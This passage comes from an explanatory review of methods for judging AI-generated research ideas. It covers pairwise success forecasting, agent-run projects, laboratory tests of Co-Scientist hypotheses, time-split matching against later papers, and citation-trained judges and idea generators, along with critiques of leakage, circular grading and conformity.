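A smaller model can do about as well on similar questions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It got 77.1% of the test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task.

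Mule and colleagues count an answer as right only if the model picks the winner in both possible orders. A model that guesses at random each time would therefore score 25% on average, and one that guesses once per pair and repeats its answer would score 50%. Wen and colleagues used the same rule, so GPT-4.1 may have had some ability before training even though it scored only about half. The specialists saw each pair only once, so this rule did not apply to their answers.

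The small model's advantage disappeared on less familiar questions. Its training and test ideas came from the same years and often the same leaderboards, so it could learn what usually wins on each. On 705 pairs from fields outside language processing, taken from leaderboards with results published since 2024, it scored 46%, the same as GPT-5. The best of several trained versions reached 49%. That version also scored 67% on the pairs collected by Wen and colleagues, but its explanations often became superficial. It sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. Newer methods do tend to win on leaderboards, but recency can't help in choosing among proposals that a language model generated at the same time.

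If a predictor could pick the better of two new proposals 77% of the time, its scores would correlate with their results at about 0.75, and the top-scoring proposal out of 1,000 would have results about 2.4 standard deviations above average. At 64% accuracy, that would fall to about 1.4. Both are higher than the 1.0 in the earlier example, but the only evidence from unpublished ideas is for 64% accuracy, and it comes from 33 pairs.

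### The next step in an investigation

Researchers also make many smaller choices during a project, and a model can suggest what to try next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of such suggestions, based on sessions from January to March 2026 in which the company's researchers worked with Claude models on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

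Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Each figure is uncertain by about 8 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is unclear.

Anthropic points out that these figures don't show that Claude chooses better than a researcher, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. This is the selection effect in reverse, since almost any alternative looks good next to someone's worst decisions, and the same researcher might have chosen better on another day. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and the 20% held generally, Claude would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers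 chose badly in more than two thirds of their decisions.

The judging is another weakness, because nobody carried out the suggestions and the judge had to predict where they would have led. Having the researcher's eventual solution helps it recognise steps towards that solution, but it may undervalue a different route that would have worked as well. A Claude model may also favour suggestions that resemble its own. The second set shows that it doesn't always favour Claude's, though a smaller bias could remain.

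### Agents that run the whole project

An AI agent, a language model that can use a computer and act over many steps, can test ideas as well as propose them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and access to graphics processors. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

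The original researchers said the agents' first ideas resembled their own initial approaches. The agents also did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Their main problem was that they rejected good hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The other agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half their credit unspent.

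AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the researchers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments.

The study covers only two questions. The reviewers had already answered those questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. A funder could use agents like these to try a thousand ideas cheaply, but would have to treat their reports of failure with caution.

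### Hypotheses in the laboratory

Biologists have tested some AI-generated hypotheses on living cells. Many of these came from Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases.

In the first case, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts reviewed the suggestions, and in laboratory tests several drugs and combinations killed leukaemia cells at concentrations relevant to treatment. In the second case, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three types of drug the system recommended had a significant effect against liver fibrosis, or scarring.

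In the third case, researchers at Imperial College London asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found an answer but not yet published it. Co-Scientist proposed essentially the same answer, that the DNA uses the tails of various viruses to enter new hosts. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026) reports that this took about two days. This shows that the system can reach a correct explanation, but the researchers had already tested it.

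Other groups have reported successes too. Galileo's *Ecco Co-Scientist, il “torneo” per scienziati (artificiali) di Google* describes how a group at the University of Edinburgh experimentally confirmed a hypothesis about why the liver drug resmetirom helps only some patients.

These cases show that some of Co-Scientist's hypotheses hold up when tested, but there are too few cases to show what fraction do. Two successes out of three are compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Experts also worked with the system in all three of Google's cases, so the results partly reflect their skill in asking questions and choosing among the answers.

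A successful laboratory test is also only the first step for a possible treatment. Nature Asia notes that the treatments suggested by Robin, a similar system, still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Zitnik (2026) adds in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that, unlike a test in mathematics, each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

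The cost of trying an idea can matter a great deal, as in a case that *Nature* reported in September 2026 and Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) summarises. In July, Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is not properly regulated in most cancers. Overnight the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which was to glue together the clusters of proteins that switch on the MYC gene so that cells could no longer read it. A company co-founded by the head of Pertl's laboratory was trying to dissolve such clusters, and a colleague said that they had never thought of anything like the system's proposal.

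Pertl and her colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting Co-Scientist, which had mistaken the clusters for the drug when they were the target. A few weeks later she repeated the request, limiting the research to the time and budget of a doctoral project, and it returned no viable hypothesis. The gluing idea may still be worth pursuing for a larger laboratory. 张 reports that researchers found it conceptually attractive, but they were judging only a proposal. The AI ideas in language processing were also rated as proposals, and their ratings fell once somebody tried them.

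### When a trial gives the wrong answer

Trials favour ideas that pay off quickly. Si and colleagues limited their study to new ways of prompting language models, so that a researcher could test each idea within three months. That limit would have excluded a proposal to follow the same patients for ten years. If a developer trained a model to propose ideas that succeed in such trials, the model would learn to avoid slow projects, even valuable ones.

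A trial can also fail because it was carried out badly. Suppose the researcher testing the five-language method used a poor translation program that made matching answers look different. The method would put warnings on many true statements and appear useless, though it might have worked with a better translator.

How much a failure should count against an idea depends on how good the test was. Say an idea has a 20% chance of working, and a careful test would detect a working idea 80% of the time and wrongly pass a useless one 5% of the time. If the idea fails, its chance of working drops to 5%:

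(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05

A weaker test might detect a working idea only 30% of the time. An idea that fails such a test still has about a 16% chance of working, so the failure is little reason to abandon it. Both agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after tests that were probably closer to this weaker kind.

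## Comparing AI ideas with papers published later

Si and colleagues spent about $120,000 on having researchers try 43 ideas. A cheaper method is to give a system only older literature, collect its ideas, and compare them with what other people published later. This measures *anticipation*, the extent to which an idea matches research that people later carried out. A match with a later paper counts in an idea's favour, whereas in a novelty check a match with an earlier paper counts against it.

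### The time split

Researchers measure anticipation with a *time split*. They choose a cutoff date, let the system use only what was known before it, and score the system's ideas against what came after. With a 2023 cutoff, a funder in 2026 can immediately compare the ideas with three years of results.

The score will be too high if knowledge from after the cutoff reaches the system, a problem known as *leakage*. Leakage can happen through a search engine, even one restricted by date, because people update old pages. *OracleProto* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast events, checked 10,000 search results that had passed a date filter and found a fact from after the cutoff in 137 of them (1.37%). If such results turn up at random, a system that reads 50 filtered results has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one that leaks.

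Knowledge of later work can also come from the model's own training data. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, warns that telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't work. It therefore uses only papers made public after every tested model's training data ended. It dates each paper by its first appearance anywhere, which excluded 95 candidates because their preprints had appeared earlier.

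Asking a model about the later papers only partly checks whether it saw them in training. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which presents a system of agents that propose research ideas, asked five models about ten such papers and found no sign of reliable recall, but acknowledges that a model could still remember a paper's method in other words. The safest choice is to use only papers published after the model's training data ends, but then researchers must wait for those papers to appear, unless they train a new model only on old text.

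### Two hundred ideas and 27,589 papers

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, set the cutoff at June 2023 and compared two systems on ten topics in AI. Both used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One system started from a real paper, searched for related work from before the cutoff, and wrote an idea that built on it. The other received only the name of the topic. Each system wrote 100 ideas, which Jiang scored as follows:

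1. Jiang collected 27,589 AI papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.
2. A program converted each idea, and each paper's title and abstract, into a list of 768 numbers. Texts about similar subjects get similar lists, and the program measured the similarity on a scale where 1 is the maximum.
3. For each idea, the program found the 20 most similar papers and kept those with a similarity of at least 0.96.
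4. Each paper received a score of 0.6 × its normalised citations, plus 0.4 if it had appeared at one of seven leading conferences. Normalised citations run from 0 for the least cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most cited.
5. The idea's score was the highest score among its matching papers, or 0 if it had none.

For example, if an idea's best match was a conference paper with a tenth of the maximum citations, the idea would score 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.46. An AI judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, also rated every idea from 1 to 10.

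| Measure | With literature search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HindSight score, mean | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| HindSight score, median | 0.403 | 0 |
| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Matching papers per idea | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| AI judge, overall | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| AI judge, novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| AI judge, expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| AI judge, feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

The system with literature search had a mean HindSight score 2.5 times as high as the one without, but the AI judge rated the two almost equally overall. Among the ideas from the system with search, those the judge rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29), while those it rated as more feasible tended to have higher ones (0.25). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research. For example, the judge gave 8 out of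 10 to a proposed game-theoretic framework for multi-agent systems that matched no later paper.

### What earns a high score

The median was 0.403, so a typical idea from the better system almost certainly got 0.4 for matching a conference paper and 0.003 for that paper's citations, which means the paper had about 0.5% of the maximum. To reach 0.403 through citations alone, a paper would need two thirds of the maximum. The score therefore mainly measures whether an idea resembled a paper that one of seven conferences had accepted, and the two NeurIPS committees of 2014 showed how much acceptance depends on luck.

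The matches also seem loose. Many of the nine matching papers per idea probably share only its subject, because other researchers would be unlikely to publish a specific idea nine times in 30 months. The similarity between two AI texts nearly always fell between 0.91 and 0.98, a narrow range that makes it hard to tell a shared idea from a shared topic. Jiang acknowledges that the program matches by topic and may miss similar methods described in different terms.

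Jiang chose the threshold of 0.96 partly because it separated the two systems well. The mean score of the system with literature search was only 1.1 times the other's at 0.93, but 3.8 times at 0.965. It led at every threshold tested, but the figure of 2.5 depends on the choice of 0.96. It may have led simply because it starts from a real paper, and so tends to write about the detailed subjects researchers work on, in the vocabulary they use.

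### Six months inside the answer period

Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model could train on text from the first fifth of the period it was supposed to predict. This overlap increases the risk of leakage, although Jiang describes it as a safety margin against leakage.

The paper's most impressive match falls in those months. An idea for a "multimodal adapter framework for controllable text-to-image diffusion" matched *IP-Adapter*, which had 1,397 citations, with a similarity of 0.977. In *IP-Adapter*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a small add-on that lets an existing image generator take a picture as a prompt alongside text. They posted the paper in August 2023, so Llama's training data may have included it or text about it.

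This doesn't prove that the model copied the idea. Ye and colleagues cite earlier add-ons for image generators, including ControlNet and T2I-Adapter, and someone who knew those could have come up with another. But the match is also weak evidence of foresight, since the field was already building such add-ons.

Both systems used the same model, so leakage may not explain the difference between them. It could still have helped one more than the other if starting from a particular paper made the model more likely to recall the work that followed it. Jiang could check this by removing every paper from before 2024, which would leave two full years of papers, and scoring the ideas again.

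### The negative link with novelty

The correlation of −0.29 doesn't show that the AI judge was wrong about novelty, because a score that rewards resemblance to published papers will tend to be lower for unusual ideas. Imagine a judge who sorts 100 ideas without a single mistake into 50 familiar and 50 unusual ones. More people work on familiar ideas, so 46 of those match a later paper, compared with 34 of the unusual ones. The correlation between being unusual and having a match is then

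(34 × 4 − 46 × 16) / √(50 × 50 × 80 × 20) = −0.30

which is almost exactly what Jiang found. With only 100 ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to −0.10. Jiang may be right that the judge was too generous to grand, vague proposals, and some of the examples support this. To test it, somebody would have to read the unmatched ideas and separate the vague ones from those that were specific but that nobody had pursued.

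### Training a model to anticipate

Researchers can also train a model to write proposals that match later papers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), using a measure they call the *Future Alignment Score*. They took 819 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2025. For each paper, language models extracted the research question without revealing the answer, and chose up to five earlier papers that had probably inspired the work.

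The model being tested received the question and the earlier papers, then wrote a proposal. A program found the ten most similar papers from 2025, and an AI judge scored from 1 to 10 how closely each one matched the proposal. The Future Alignment Score is the highest of these ten scores. Wang and colleagues multiply it by ten when they report averages.

The training examples came from 2,823 papers from the 2024 conferences. One language model rewrote each paper as a proposal, and another wrote the reasoning that might have led to it. After training on these examples, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters raised its score from 63.0 to 69.7, and two smaller models gained about three points each. The gains are larger than chance would explain, but the largest is only two thirds of a point on the judge's original scale.

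Much of the score comes from the question. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 62.6 with the question alone and 51.3 with the earlier papers alone. Human researchers had already chosen that question as worth a paper, so the test mostly measures how a model would approach a given problem.

Leakage is possible here too, because a conference paper may have been online long before the conference. In one example, a trained model proposed to study "Long-Context Retrieval Heads", small parts of a language model that copy information from a long text. The AI judge gave the model's hypothesis 9 out of 10 for similarity to a 2025 conference paper on retrieval heads. But a preprint of that paper had been online since April 2024, so the term may have been in the model's training data.

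Wang and colleagues also asked graduate students with reviewing experience to compare proposals without knowing their source. The trained model's proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10 against proposals that a language model had derived from published papers. All three students judging a pair agreed on at most 12% of these pairs, and they would have agreed on 11% if each had picked "A", "B" or "tie" at random. The even result may therefore only mean that the students couldn't tell which proposals were better. They preferred the trained model's proposals to the untrained model's more consistently, with all three agreeing on 27% to 32% of pairs, so the training did make the proposals more appealing to readers.

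#### Two proposals carried out

Wang and colleagues then had an AI coding agent carry out two of the trained model's high-scoring proposals, with a little human help. In the first, a language model tries several kinds of reasoning on a problem and keeps the answer on which most attempts agree. This method solved 50 of 100 competition mathematics problems, and the best existing method solved 48, which is the source of the reported 4.17% gain in accuracy (2/48). The new method also used about 14 calls to the model per problem, compared with five for the existing method, and did worse on a test of logical reasoning, scoring 88% against 92%.

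The second proposal was a way to merge several specialised models into one by discarding more of each model's changes in the layers where the models conflict. On 200 questions from each of several language tests, it did about as well as the simpler method of discarding the same share in every layer. On one test the scores were 75.5% and 75.0%, and on another both methods scored 60.5%. On image recognition, the proposed method scored 49.3%, while the best existing method scored 53.0%.

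Both proposals were clear enough for an agent to carry out, and not all AI proposals are. But the trials can't show whether a high Future Alignment Score predicts success, because nobody tried low-scoring proposals for comparison.

### Ninety thousand proposals

*IdeaTaste* scores whole collections of AI proposals in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (learned simulations of an environment). Agents running on six language models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026. The study found the AI proposals weaker on concrete approaches than on broad directions.

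A language model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. An AI judge compared each human paper with the five most similar proposals and recorded the headings under which at least one proposal matched it. Rarer matches count for more. The weight of a heading is −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. Among the human papers on machine learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another paper and 4% shared an approach, so the weights are 1.8 for the problem and 4.6 for the approach.

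The researchers define the human level as the rate at which the 2026 papers match one another. On average, the AI proposals reached 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. No collection reached half the human level on either measure, and writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

For example, some language models consist of many parts, called experts, and lose time when they have to fetch an expert from slow memory. A 2026 paper proposed retraining the component that chooses the experts so that it reuses those already loaded. One AI proposal had the same idea. Another would leave the model unchanged and predict which experts it will need, so that they can be fetched early. The second proposal received no credit for its approach, though it might work just as well.

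The comparison with the human level is somewhat unfair to the AI systems. Someone writing a paper in August 2026 could build on results from that March, but the agents couldn't search anything published after 2025. Leakage doesn't seem to have raised the scores much. Four of the six models date from 2026 and may have been trained on some of the papers, yet they reached only 14% of the human level for ideas. The two older models, which can't have been trained on any of them, reached 26%.

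### Do matching proposals look better?

*IdeaTaste* also tested whether unmatched proposals might be good ideas that the field had overlooked. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. The table shows the average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, with 48 documents in each row.

| Documents | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
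| AI proposals with a match | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals without a match | 37.9 | 46.6 |
| 2026 papers with a match | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| 2026 papers without a match | 49.0 | 72.4 |

The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Those proposals' lower ratings for expected success support this, but the overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals differ by only 1.3 points. Among the human papers, those without a match seemed slightly more likely to succeed than those with one.

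These ratings are also only readers' opinions, which poorly predicted the results of Si and colleagues' trials. The reviewers saw the papers' abstracts, which usually mention results, while the proposals had no results to report. Reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, so they often knew what they were rating. A few excellent proposals among the 48 unmatched ones would also barely change the average.

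The differences between models fit less well with the view that matching measures quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest, 46.9. When the models chose their own topics in machine learning systems, DeepSeek's proposals covered 0.9% of the weighted content of the human ideas, compared with 4.3% for Llama's. The ratings are rough because each model had only 16 rated proposals, but a funder who chose between these two models by their matches would have picked the one reviewers rated lower.

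### The conformity objection

If AI ideas are scored by whether later papers match them, a fashionable idea can get full marks while a good idea that nobody else had gets none. Suppose two ideas are equally good, but fifty teams work on the subject of the first and two on the subject of the second. If each team independently has a 5% chance of publishing something close to the idea before the test ends, the first idea has a 92% chance of a match and the second has a 10% chance. Most of the matching papers in a popular subject may also go unread five years later.

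Human researchers would often fail such a test too. Of the 2026 machine learning systems papers in *IdeaTaste*, 96% took an approach that none of the five most similar papers from the same months took. If those researchers had submitted their plans as proposals, and their own papers had been left out of the comparison, they would probably have received no credit for the original part of their ideas.

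All three papers acknowledge the problem. Jiang calls it an acceptable trade-off, because predicting real research trends is worth measuring even if it isn't all that matters, and notes that an idea may score zero just because nobody pursued it within 30 months. *IdeaTaste* claims less for its measure. It counts weak papers like any others, because they also show what researchers chose to work on, and it doesn't treat a high match rate as proof of quality.

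Wang and colleagues give the fullest reply, arguing that most research is incremental and recombines recent work, and that their score suits assistants for that kind of research. They use the best match instead of the average so that a proposal has to resemble one specific paper and can't score well just by being typical of its topic. They accept that the score doesn't suit ideas that would transform a field, and that one year is too short for subjects such as biology or mathematics, where an important idea can take five years or more to spread.

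These replies are convincing if the score is only one measurement among several. They are less convincing if developers train models on it, as Jiang suggests doing with HindSight instead of AI judges' ratings. A model trained to maximise its HindSight score would learn to write ideas that resemble ordinary conference papers, because most of the available points go to such ideas. Wang and colleagues warn that training on their own score alone will also make models drift towards mainstream topics, and they recommend adding a reward for novelty or variety.

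### What a match does show

A close match with a later paper shows that somebody thought the idea was worth the effort and that it was feasible enough to produce a paper. If researchers have ruled out leakage, it also shows that the model could reach the idea from the older literature, perhaps before anyone had published it. A match is better evidence of feasibility than a reader's guess, but it doesn't show that the idea succeeded, because papers can report disappointing results or turn out to be wrong.

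As with the five-language method, the value of such an idea depends on how long the field would have taken to produce it anyway. None of the three tests accounts for this delay. HindSight may even score early matches higher, because older papers have had longer to collect citations, although late matches would have saved the field the most time.

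## Citations as a delayed measure of worth

Jiang's HindSight score gives an idea credit for the citations of a later paper that resembles it. Other researchers use citations more directly, by training one language model to predict which papers will be cited most, then training a second to write ideas that the first rates highly. Citations suit this purpose because researchers have already cited or ignored tens of millions of papers, so nobody has to pay to collect the data.

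### Uptake, quality and benefit

Citations measure *uptake*, or how much other people build on a piece of work. Uptake is different from the work's quality (whether it is sound and well done) and from its benefit to people outside the field.

Suppose a researcher tests the five-language method carefully and finds that it doesn't work. The study saves others two months each, but few people cite it because nobody uses the method. Now suppose the method works and 300 later papers refine it on the same 2,000 questions. The public still gains nothing, because every company finds the method too slow to put in a product. Or suppose an engineer reads the original paper and builds the warnings into a search engine. Millions of people benefit, but the paper gets no citations from this because the engineer doesn't publish anything.

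Poor papers can also be widely cited. In 1998 *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. Researchers have cited it more than a thousand times, mostly to reject it, but a citation count doesn't distinguish those citations from approving ones.

Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, had three people rate 300 AI papers for novelty, soundness and potential impact. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.43 with citation counts, so the more cited of two papers would have the higher rating about 65% of the time. If the raters recognised famous papers, the true link between judged quality and citations is weaker.

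### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations it can expect over all future years:

I(p) = Σ E[cₜ(p)]

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations paper p receives in year t, and E is the expected value. Nobody can observe this sum, so the researchers used citation counts to date.

The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, 83% of them from physics, drawn from 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024. The papers in each pair come from the same subfield and about the same time, and the more cited one leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies because the lead of 8 is 40% of 20, but a pair with 100 and 75 doesn't because the lead is only 25%.

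Scientific Judge, the model being trained, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes it more likely to reason as it did in its successful attempts. In one example, the trained judge compared a new training algorithm with a method for generating training data. It correctly chose the algorithm, partly on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer than data pipelines. One can predict demand this way without knowing whether the algorithm works.

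The table shows the accuracy of the largest Qwen3 version, with 30 billion parameters, before and after training. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training years | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
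| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Conference reviewers' scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without such training, so the trained judge's lead could be due to chance. The pairs were also easier than most real choices. In the first test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The reviewers' scores came from papers in the top and bottom tenths of their year.

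The judge's skill carried over only partly to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained a version on computer science alone, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the version trained on every field in the training set. In biology, which was not in either version's training data, the full version judged only nine more of the 160 pairs correctly, which could be luck.

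The 2025 papers are a weaker test of foresight than they seem. The researchers counted their citations in July 2026, when the papers were 7 to 19 months old, so the test provides little evidence about long-term impact. The judge could also have learned which subjects became popular during 2025, because the citation counts used for training appear to date from December 2025. This probably explains little of the result, however, because the judge still scored 81.4% on papers from September to December 2025.

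Tong and colleagues take the judge's success on reviewers' scores and online attention as a sign that it has learned something general about scientific value. But the attention score counts mentions in sources such as news, social media and patents, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't measure quality. The same result would appear if the judge had instead learned what attracts attention.

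### A generator trained against the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge as the reward model for a generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up idea. It writes eight ideas per paper, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. An idea's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so an idea with five wins earns 0.71.

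The researchers had the generator propose an idea for each of 200 papers, once before training and once after. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which of the two ideas would get more citations. The trained generator won 81.5% of these comparisons, and 83.0% on another 200 papers published after those used in training.

Much of this gain didn't depend on citations. Tong and colleagues trained another generator using an ordinary Qwen model that had never been trained on citation data as the judge, and that generator's win rates were 73.0% and 70.5%. Citation training therefore added 8.5 and 12.5 points, while most of the rest came from learning to produce output that any language model would rate highly.

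The trained generator's ideas also won 54% of comparisons with ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30% before training. Those three models again voted on the comparisons, so each helped judge its own ideas.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. They support the voting by noting that the three models together picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of the pairs in the first test. But that test used real papers, whose abstracts mostly report results, and an abstract for an untested idea can only describe expected results.

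### Avoiding a circular test

If the judge used to train a generator also grades it, a high grade shows only that the training worked. Grading with other language models helps only if they don't share the judge's mistakes. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried to reduce this circularity in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*.

One study took about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and used a language model to extract each paper's research goal and its idea for reaching it, leaving out the results. The study divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five classes, from "very low" (up to 0.32 citations a year) to "very high" (40 or more). A ten-year-old paper with 120 citations and a two-year-old paper with 24 both have 12 a year, so both are in the middle class.

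A reward model learned to use a paper's goal and idea to predict which of five citation classes it belonged to. It chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and 20% for guessing, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true classes. That correlation would be lower in practice for two reasons. The classes in the test were nearly equal in size, although very highly cited papers are rare, and including so many extreme cases raises the correlation. The test papers also came from the same years as the training papers, so the model could already have learned which subjects would become popular.

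Kale and colleagues took three precautions against circularity:

1. They trained the reward model on one half of the papers, and trained and tested the generator on the other half.
2. They graded the generated ideas with three OpenAI models instead of the reward model.
3. They showed the graders the idea that human researchers had actually published for the same goal, and asked whether the generated idea was impactful by comparison.

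The table shows how often the graders said yes, for 7,472 goals.

| Grader | Before training | After imitating published ideas | After training on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three graders preferred the generator trained on the reward, so its ideas became more appealing even to models that had no part in the training. But GPT-4.1 approved four times as many of them as GPT-5.1, so we can't tell from the percentages how many of the ideas are good.

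Kale and colleagues also report a score that gives more weight to success against highly cited ideas, from 1 point for the lowest class to 5 for the highest. The published figures don't fit this formula. With 3,860 successes worth at least 1 point each, the average should be at least 0.93, but the paper gives 0.763. The unweighted percentages are safer to use.

The human ideas give the graders a fixed point of comparison, but the assessment of the generated idea is still only a language model's judgment. Only the human idea has a citation count, and nobody knows how many citations the generated one would have received.

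### Forecasts within a narrow field

Other tests suggest that language models are much worse at predicting uptake when the papers are more alike. Ding and colleagues collected 3,200 papers from three subfields of AI: time series forecasting, sparse attention and image generation. At each of 18 monthly cutoffs, from June 2024 to November 2025, they asked the models to score the papers of the following two months. They measured uptake by combining a paper's citations, influential citations, online attention and the stars its code had received on GitHub.

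General language models rated new papers from 1 to 10 after being given 30 example papers with their eventual outcomes. Their average rank correlations with the outcome were all below 0.25, and GPT-4.1's was only 0.07. A small version of Scientific Judge averaged about 0.24, which corresponds to picking the better of two random papers 58% of the time. A standard regression on the papers' text did better, at about 0.32.

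The same small version gets 77% on Tong and colleagues' main test, which is easier partly because it leaves out close calls. Knowing which subjects are popular also helps more on that test than it does within image generation alone, because a single subfield label can cover all of computer vision, where some subjects are much more popular than others.

Ding and colleagues' method, FAME, averaged a correlation above 0.5 by modelling fashion explicitly. It places each paper on a map where similar papers lie close together, and tracks how the centre of each topic moves over time. A new paper scores highly if it lies ahead of the centre in the direction the topic is moving. When the researchers showed FAME's scores to the language models, the models' correlations rose to between 0.32 and 0.40, so combining the scores with the models' opinions gave a worse forecast than FAME alone.

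FAME leads partly because it had information that a real forecaster would lack. For the June 2024 cutoff, it was trained only on older papers, but with the citations and stars those papers had at the end of the study, well over a year later. The language models were given such outcomes for 30 papers, while FAME had them for its whole training set. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that using final outcomes differs from real-time forecasting.

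*TastyBench*, an early research update posted online, also found language models poor at this task. *TastyBench* uses *citation velocity*, the slope b of a straight line fitted to a paper's citations over time:

citations(t) = a + bt

A paper that rises steadily from 10 citations in month 3 to 34 in month 15 has a velocity of 2 citations a month. The test used 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared summaries that left out the papers' results, and all three predicted velocity about equally poorly. According to a later version of the post, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, Gemini's score rose to 0.525 when it could read the papers' full introductions and methods, which often discuss results.

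With so few papers, a judge with a true correlation of 0.3 could easily appear to have none. Every paper also had at least 20 citations, so the test didn't show whether the models could tell successful papers from ignored ones. The researchers suspect that citations are a flawed proxy for taste.

In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models an offline archive of evidence from before January 2025 and checked their forecasts in November 2025. One task was to pick the most cited of four papers from the same 2025 language-processing conference. Letting a model search the archive with software tools raised its accuracy on the citation tasks by about 10 percentage points. But the archive listed older papers' citations as of October 2025, so a model could see which subjects had been popular during the forecast period. The conferences took place in spring and summer, so the citation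 counts being forecast also mostly reflected a paper's first few months.

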